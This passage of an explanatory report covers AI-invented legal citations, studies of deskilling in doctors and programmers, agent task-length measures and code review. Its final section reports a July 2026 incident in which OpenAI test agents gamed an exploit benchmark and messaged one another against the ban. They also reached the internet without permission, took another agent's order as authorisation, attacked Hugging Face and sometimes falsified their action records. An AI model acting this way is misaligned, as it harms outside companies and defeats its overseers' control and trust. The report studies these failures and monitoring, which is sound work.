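| Error rate halves and use doubles | 200,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Error rate halves and courts record twice the share | 100,000 | 1,000 | 400 |

If the number of recorded cases fell from 400 to 200, false citations could have halved, or judges could simply be writing about fewer of them. If the number stayed at 400, false citations could still have fallen if courts were checking more closely. Errors that lawyers catch before filing never enter the count, while those that judges catch add to it.

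The kind of error may also be changing. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), a federal appeals court observed that the errors are now often false quotations from real cases. These are harder to notice than invented cases, because a quick search confirms that the cited case exists. A drop in recorded errors could therefore partly reflect that they are harder to catch.

Court decisions also lag behind the filings they concern. In *Fletcher*, the court questioned the lawyer roughly three months after she filed the document and penalised her two months after that. Decisions from the summer of 2026 may therefore concern filings written in the spring, using the models available then.

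Researchers could separate these explanations by taking a random sample of filings each quarter and checking every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. If 1% of filings contained an invented case, a sample of about 4,000 would usually estimate the rate to within 0.3 percentage points. They would also need a sample from before ChatGPT, because people made mistakes then too. When Liu and colleagues tested an AI checker on old filings, it found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made.

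AI could do only some of this checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of a set of excerpts from real filings and asked AI agents to find them. An agent using GPT‑5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged actually contained one. Anthropic's Claude Code, using Opus 4.8, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of the passages it flagged contained one. Errors would be much rarer in a random sample of filings, so a person would have to weed out many more false alarms for each real error.

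### What false citations cost

The most serious recent example comes from the murder case of Hannah Payne, who is serving life in prison plus 13 years. After she asked a Georgia trial court for a new trial, a prosecutor wrote a proposed order for the judge to sign. It rejected her request and cited invented cases. The judge adopted much of the order, including the invented citations, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026).

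The case then went to the Georgia Supreme Court, where the prosecutor again filed unreliable citations. At a hearing in March 2026, the chief justice counted at least five citations of cases that don't exist and five more that did not support the prosecutor's argument, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports that in May the court cancelled the trial judge's order, sent the case back, and suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months. The cancelled order had refused a woman a new trial, relying partly on decisions that don't exist.

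A lawyer's mistake can also harm the client. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York entered a default judgment against the company Affable Avenue in a trademark lawsuit because its lawyer kept filing false citations despite warnings, so Affable lost without a decision on the merits. The company's likely remedy is to sue the lawyer, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) points out.

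Many other cases end less badly. The appeals court in *Fletcher* found 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in one filing and fined the lawyer $2,500, but her side had already won the appeal. A clerk told a Louisiana lawyer that his draft contained invented quotations. He asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven bad quotations and fined him $1,000, but still granted part of his request.

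Fines are probably a small part of the total cost, because somebody has to look for each judgment that doesn't exist. If every case in the database took opponents and courts 20 hours at $200 an hour (both numbers are guesses), the total would be about $9 million. That is modest for more than three years of errors around the world, and Charlotin himself says there are not that many cases, all things considered. But the estimate leaves out undetected citations, which may change a judge's decision, and one ruling like Payne's could matter more than hundreds of afternoons spent checking.

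It also leaves out the benefits. Someone facing eviction who can't afford a lawyer may file a better argument with AI than without it, even if one citation is wrong. Nobody has counted how many such people AI has helped, and a court has no reason to mention AI when every citation is correct.

### Whether lawyers' existing duties are enough

One view is that invented citations are an old kind of carelessness and need no new rules, because lawyers already have a duty to file accurate documents and courts can punish those who don't. The court that decided *Fletcher* accepted this argument in 2024, when it dropped a proposal to make all filers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. Many commenters had called the proposal unnecessary.

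Two years later, the same court wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". Existing duties had allowed it to punish the lawyer in *Fletcher* but had not prevented the growth in cases. It is unclear whether the certificate would have done better, since a lawyer can sign one without reading the cases. Some judges now require one anyway. *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Emadi, 2026) applies the requirement in a Georgia court to proposed orders as well as ordinary filings, and to people without lawyers.

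Professional duties have little force over people who represent themselves, because they have no licence to lose. New York judges have not imposed large fines on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). Leniency seems fair when someone has no easy way to check a citation. Commercial legal databases in the United States charge up to $100 per search, and the free ones are incomplete. Canada has a free public database that covers all its courts, so one tribunal there could reasonably expect people to do "a simple search".

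Courts catch many false citations because an opponent can gain by exposing them and a judge doesn't want to rely on them, but some slip through. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the public prosecutor for England and Wales, cited two invented cases that went unnoticed at an early stage of a British case, according to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*. Lawyers on both sides later questioned them, before they could affect the judgment. The CPS called it "an isolated incident", Legal Cheek reported. In November 2026, judges criticised another CPS lawyer over an invented case, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

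Scientific papers have no opposing side to check their references, and false ones usually go uncorrected. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 that appeared to be fabricated. Unlike Charlotin, the team knew how many papers it had examined, so it could calculate a rate. That rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. AI is probably the main cause, but the researchers don't rule out others, such as businesses that sell fake papers.

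Even when the number of references examined is known, the count of invented ones depends heavily on the method. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references from a wider range of papers, including preprints, and estimated that 146,932 invented ones appeared in 2025 alone. If all 111 million dated from that year, the rate would still be more than 30 times the one Topaz's team found. The difference may come partly from the preprints and partly from how each study decided that a reference was false.

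Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers that Topaz's team found. They had corrected or retracted the other 1.6%, but never because of the invented references (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*). The affected papers include 79 systematic reviews, which doctors may use to write treatment guidelines.

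## Skills that fade when AI does the work

A lawyer who has read hundreds of judgments can often sense that a quotation is wrong before she looks it up. If AI finds and summarises her cases for five years, she may lose that sense. The loss will become visible only when the tool stops working or makes a mistake she would once have caught.

Losing a skill because AI does the work is called deskilling. A trainee who relies on AI from the start may never acquire the skill, which is a different problem with different remedies. Some skills can also be lost without harm. In Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, the physician Robert Wachter considers it harmless that many doctors today would struggle to examine a heart as 18th-century doctors did, without a stethoscope.

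In a US survey of health workers cited in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. But the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, from Poland, with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths that could turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth.

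At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that draws a box around suspicious growths on the screen. The clinics were taking part in a trial, so the tool was on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

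| | Procedures | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the doctors found adenomas in six fewer patients per hundred than they had before the clinics introduced the tool (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 fewer), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. They found adenomas more often with AI on than with it off, but no more often than before the clinics had it.

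The clinics also did 74% more procedures after Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors may have missed more growths. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so it can't rule this out.

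The extra patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find, but this probably explains only part of the fall. To explain all of it, their detection rate would have had to be about 14%, half the earlier average. The study found roughly that rate in patients under 60, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result.

The decline was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The women therefore account for about two-thirds of the missing detections, so much of the overall result depends on five people. Clinics with the highest starting rates fell furthest, perhaps because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain the differences between clinics, but it would explain the fall in the average for all four only if the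 earlier months were unusually good by chance for the whole group.

Lack of practice is also a poor explanation, because the doctors still did 648 procedures without AI, only 18% fewer than before. Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was marking growths. Doctors who get used to waiting for AI to mark growths may keep waiting when they work without it.

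The number of advanced adenomas found, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about six per 100 procedures. If the doctors did get worse, they seem to have missed mainly less dangerous growths, though advanced adenomas are too rare to be sure of this from a study of this size.

### With AI, and after its removal

Randomised trials have found that AI helps doctors detect adenomas while it is switched on. A 2025 analysis of 28 trials with 23,861 participants, cited in the review *Colorectal Cancer*, found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by a relative 20%, for example from 25% to 30%, and reduced the adenoma miss rate by 55%. However, many of the additional growths are tiny, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer bowel cancers or deaths. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings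 in a High-Risk Population* found no significant overall improvement in the detection rate where it was already high, but some benefit for junior endoscopists.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the same doctors work both with and without it, and using it may make them worse at working without it. In the Polish clinics, detection with AI was 13% higher than on days without it but 11% lower than before AI was introduced.

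A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of procedures in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

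| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise from 31.9% to 39.5% was statistically significant. After adjustment for the older patients in the last phase, the less experienced doctors kept almost none of their gain, although they kept part of it in the unadjusted figures.

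Both studies may be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish ones were switching between days with and without it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. The Norwegian trial also excluded growths under 5 millimetres, where much of the Polish decline may have been. Its experienced doctors gained nothing from the tool, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. These doctors' results are compatible with anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%, so they do not rule out a loss large enough to matter.

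### Programmers learning something new

The endoscopists already had their skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested whether people learn a new one while AI is helping them. The 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that handle several jobs at once. They had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

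The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz. Anthropic's summary gives the other group's average as 67%, though its chart shows about 65%. The summary calls this "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, which means the AI group scored about a quarter lower. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Engineers without AI made more errors during the task and had to fix them on their own, which may be how they learned.

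Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
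| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as engineers without AI, and finished roughly three minutes sooner. But the groups were very small, and people chose their own approach. Someone who already half understands Trio may be more inclined to ask about concepts, and would have scored well anyway. The study makes no causal claim about these patterns. It also tested people within minutes of finishing, so the results don't show whether the gap would last a month or disappear once they used Trio every day.

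### Students, lawyers and competition programmers

Students in another experiment learned more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those who had access to AI while studying scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

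The results may differ partly because people used the AI differently. Contractor and Reyes classed 61% of the AI users as working with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and only 9% as having it do the work. In the programming experiment, 12 of the 24 people in the table relied on the assistant to write or repair their code. The students also had the same limits on their time with or without AI, so when AI saved them some writing, they read more. Someone at work may instead finish early and start the next job.

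The 9% who had AI do the work submitted better essays than students without AI, but the essays they wrote unaided a week later were no better than the other students'. If half the students were in the AI group, that 9% is only about seven people.

Other randomised studies are similarly mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a study of 117 people in which ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what people learned. It also describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants, in which AI improved people's performance while they used it but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The loss was concentrated among those who asked for solutions rather than hints.

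In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students working with AI finished one task in about half the time but scored lower on quizzes about their work. On the later of two tests, 41% couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of those who worked without AI. Memory for a line of code is a weak measure of skill, since programmers can look at the code again. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found no loss when beginners later worked without AI, but they also had to modify code by hand during training, which may have kept them practising.

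Experienced workers could fare better or worse than novices. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which senior lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior lawyers did not. Senior lawyers may be better at recognising what is worth copying from a draft. If so, AI would most help people who learned their trade before it arrived.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those linked to teams for two elite competitions. The study is observational, so it can't show whether the elite programmers used AI better or would have improved anyway.

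An employer who sees only finished work could easily miss a loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with optional AI help and then without it, and they did worse alone than their results with AI suggested. Those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been weaker to begin with.

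### When people can no longer catch AI's errors

A loss of skill can make AI errors more harmful. The table uses invented rates to show how many growths out of 1,000 an endoscopist would miss. With AI on, a growth goes unnoticed only if both the AI and the doctor miss it, and the table assumes that they miss growths independently.

| | AI misses | Doctor misses | Missed with AI on | Missed with AI off |
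|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled doctor | 10% | 25% | 25 | 250 |
| Doctor who has lost skill | 10% | 50% | 50 | 500 |
| Same doctor, better AI | 5% | 50% | 25 | 500 |

In the last row, the clinic's results with the AI on are as good as they were at the start. The doctor's loss of skill doesn't show until the tool fails, and then misses double from 250 to 500.

The tool is still worth using. Even with the weaker AI, the doctor who has lost skill misses 50 growths, while a skilled doctor without AI misses 250. The AI would have to be off for more than 44% of procedures before patients were worse off overall, and cyberattacks and computer failures are unlikely to cause that much downtime.

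The bigger danger is with flat growths called sessile serrated lesions, which can also turn into cancer and which the AI is bad at finding. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes AI's benefit for them as smaller or inconsistent. If the AI missed all of them, the doctor's misses would double even while the tool was on and appeared to be working well. The Polish study left these lesions out of its detection rate, so it can't show whether the doctors missed more of them.

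AI tools also need supervision after their introduction. The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad told Rosenbluth that developers train algorithms for a particular moment, and that their performance can get worse as the world changes. A doctor who has stopped looking independently is poorly placed to notice this decline. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI, adds in the Science Media Centre's collection that a doctor who might have to defend overruling the AI may find it safer to agree with it.

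The programming experiment raises the same problem, because engineers must find errors when they review AI-written code. A junior engineer who has learned less about errors may approve more of the assistant's mistakes. Most people who ask a chatbot for health advice at home never had the skill to check it.

### What surgeons and pilots learned

Professions have sometimes worried about losing skills that they turned out not to need. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls fearing that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. This is one surgeon's recollection, but it shows that losing a skill is harmless only if the new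 technology can handle the emergencies that used to require it.

Autopilots haven't reached that point, and airlines still rely on pilots to take over. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori, replying to a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), cite research in which heavy automation weakened pilots' manual skills. Rosenbluth notes that pilots now receive special training to maintain those skills.

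The 2009 crash of an Air France plane over the Atlantic shows why that training matters. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane while flying by hand. All 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the crew had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. At least part of what the pilots needed was a skill they had never learned, so more practice of what they already knew would not have been enough.

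Van de Sande and colleagues similarly propose that hospitals schedule regular practice with AI switched off and track doctors' results with and without it separately. They also argue that not every decline in skill is a loss, because a doctor who spends less effort spotting growths may spend more inspecting hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to remove. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is unavailable or wrong.

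When doctors practice without AI on real patients, they miss more growths in those patients. With the invented rates above and the weaker AI, a skilled doctor misses 25 growths per 1,000 with AI and 250 without it, and a doctor who has lost skill misses 50 with it. If practice without AI fully preserved the skill, it would reduce the total missed only if it took up less than about 11% of procedures.

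Results from the Polish clinics also cast doubt on whether switching AI off is enough. After AI was introduced, it was off for 47% of their procedures, and detection still fell. If deskilling caused the fall, working without AI that often did not prevent it. Unlike a pilot who makes a mistake in a simulator, an endoscopist who misses a growth while working without AI usually doesn't find out right away. Endoscopists could get that feedback, without risk to patients, by practicing on recorded procedures in which experts have already marked every growth.

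### A study that could measure the loss

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. This design would suit a short-lived change in habits. If the loss of skill lasts, however, doctors who start with AI will carry that loss into their period without it, which would make the effect of AI harder to measure.

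To measure a lasting loss, researchers could randomly assign whole clinics to use AI or not for two or three years. Every few months, the clinics with AI would switch it off for a week, and the researchers would compare detection in the two groups then. Both groups would go through the same seasons and changes in national policy, whereas the Polish doctors were compared before and after they started using AI. At the end, the AI clinics would stop using it for several months to show whether their doctors' skills recovered.

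Such a study would need about 3,400 unaided procedures in each group to detect a fall from 28% to 25%, and more after allowing for differences between doctors. The experienced endoscopists in Norway did 1,045 in their final phase. Testing doctors on recorded procedures would cost less and let every doctor see the same growths, but people concentrate harder when they know they are being tested. If AI mainly affects how carefully doctors look during routine work, tests with recordings would miss much of the loss.

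Trainees need a separate trial because they have no earlier performance to compare their results with. Researchers would have to assign new endoscopists or programmers to train with or without AI, then test them all without it after one, two and five years. By then the tools will have changed, and some of the skills in the test may no longer matter.

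## Longer tasks for AI agents and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

Catching an AI's errors matters more as people give it longer tasks. A programmer can read ten lines of suggested code in a minute. If an agent works overnight and returns 4,000 lines, she will probably run the tests, read the parts that worry her and accept the rest.

### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks, records how long they take, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results to estimate the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

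The first two figures in the table come from METR (2026), the third from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the last from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
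| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

Since 2024, the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every three months. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too cautious.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent works alone, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The estimates are rough for long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, according to an analysis that METR (2026) published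 in March.

Nearly all the tasks involve software, and each is self-contained with a clear test of success. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the measure warns that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that depend on reading a computer screen. On that basis, a model that can handle five hours of programming might manage only three to eight minutes of clicking through websites.

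Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between tidy tests and real work is growing. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of tasks agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. METR's researchers accept that real work is messier than their tasks, so agents may well be improving quickly on METR's tasks and slowly on real work. A manager who has read about 16-hour horizons could easily give an agent a messy 16-hour job.

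METR is also running out of tasks hard enough for the newest models. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### Small error rates over many steps

An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right makes one error in every 1,000 steps on average. If any error spoils the task, and errors are independent (an error at one step makes errors at other steps no more or less likely), the chance of finishing 100 steps without an error is 0.999^100, or about 90%. The table shows the chance for other lengths and rates.

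| Steps in the task | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | under 0.01% | 37% |

An agent therefore needs an error rate ten times lower to succeed as often on a task ten times as long. The same assumptions imply that an agent is reliable only on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon. An agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of about five hours 80% of the time, and would reach 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Nobody has checked the 14-minute figure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks of each length, and it has 228 tasks in total.

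The calculation underestimates the success rate of agents that notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent fixes nine out of ten errors before they do damage, its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

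Errors also tend to recur on the same tasks. GPT‑5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours, so it should succeed about half the time on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. METR runs each task six times, and GPT‑5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on about another third. If each run were an independent coin toss, each of those outcomes would occur on only about one task in 64.

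An agent that fails a task is therefore likely to fail it again, and asking the same model to check the work may not help much. Thousands of users could also get the same error. If an agent misunderstands a rule about holiday pay, every small business that uses it for payroll could underpay its staff. But if someone looks for them, consistent failures are easier to find and fix than random ones.

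### Code review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

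The average rose from 21.2 changes per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The changes also got larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues estimate that AI itself caused a smaller increase, to about 1.5 times.

Total changes grew to 3.1 times the earlier level, faster than output per developer, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The table converts the published percentages into approximate numbers of changes, starting from 100 in early 2025.

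| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 150 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 100 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, covering 84% of changes by the end, up from about 19%. They may miss some of the same errors as the AI models that wrote the code.

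The usual signs of trouble barely changed. The share of changes that the company accepted fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they acknowledge that these measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. For example, a program that miscalculates invoices in leap years could pass every test in 2026 and produce wrong invoices in February 2028.

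Reversals also depend on someone noticing a problem, which may happen less often when fewer people read the code. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all changes grew 1.8 times, by the study's estimates. AI could have been creating more bugs, or developers could have had more time to fix old ones, and the data can't show which. The company gave its engineers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so its gains in output are probably larger than most companies would see.

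Open-source projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and that the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such signs. That gap disappeared after adjustment for differences between contributors. But among the group the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

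### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, because it wanted to know what the models could do.

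ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, which makes those tasks impossible, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

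OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to prevent them from communicating with each other, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages on an internal service that they all used. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT‑5.6 Sol.

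| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the internal service, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts the tests, and agents soon set up a new message board |
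| 11 July | Agents begin running their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the attack public |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads it to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and says so publicly |

The agents obtained some private data and got into dozens of Hugging Face's servers. After 13 July, they also took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Neither its August post nor METR's report estimates the cost of the damage, but the outside investigation alone used about $400,000 worth of computing.

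### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were apparently trying to get a good score. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to get the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each flag. They spent the next few days looking for a way to get around this check.

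METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for solutions to their tasks. Both organisations found that OpenAI's version of the scoring program never checked how an agent had obtained the flag. The agents could therefore have submitted the flags they already had, instead of breaking into another company to get around a rule that OpenAI wasn't enforcing.

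Hugging Face's account is similar. Adrien Carreira, who worked on its technical report, concluded that the agent he studied was finding out what it could do, was fairly cautious, and "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune (2026)).

The accounts agree on the main events, but the evidence about the agents' motives is weaker and comes mostly from the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They had to use GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the reading. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR can't rule out that it misled the researchers. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information, though METR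 believes any important omission is noted.

The agents influenced one another. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system because its task did not cover attacks on outside companies. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one took this as authorisation, although no person had approved anything. A few agents refused to take part, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical". But of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

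Tests of one agent at a time would probably have missed this cooperation. OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents it launched, but if it was 30,000, the 700 attackers were 2.3% of them. A tester who ran 20 agents separately might have seen several cheat or look for a way onto the internet, but none of those agents would have received a credential from one agent and an order from another. METR believes that the group achieved some things that even a very long-running agent could not have done alone.

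### How OpenAI found out and what it changed

OpenAI learned of its responsibility late. After the alert on 19 July, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

Most of the attack had ended by then, partly by luck. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all those METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

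OpenAI then isolated the research model and delayed its largest training run. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Checking alerts could become demanding at this scale. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 30,000 agents, staff would have to deal with 300 false alarms.

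OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents were very open about their actions. But OpenAI improved the monitor during its investigation, using what it had learned from this incident, so the result may partly reflect hindsight. It is also unclear how long agents will remain so open. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of their actions, though only in small experiments. They showed no sign of trying to hide their reasoning.

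### How much of it was foreseen

Researchers had known for years that AI systems cheat when it raises their score. OpenAI's post describes an agent from about ten years ago that was supposed to finish a boat race but instead went in circles, collecting the same points over and over.

Other warnings were much more recent. On 26 June, twelve days before the new message board appeared, METR (2026) reported that it had caught GPT‑5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The model cheated so much that METR's estimate of its time horizon depended heavily on how those attempts were counted. METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic had reported agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat, according to The Decoder.

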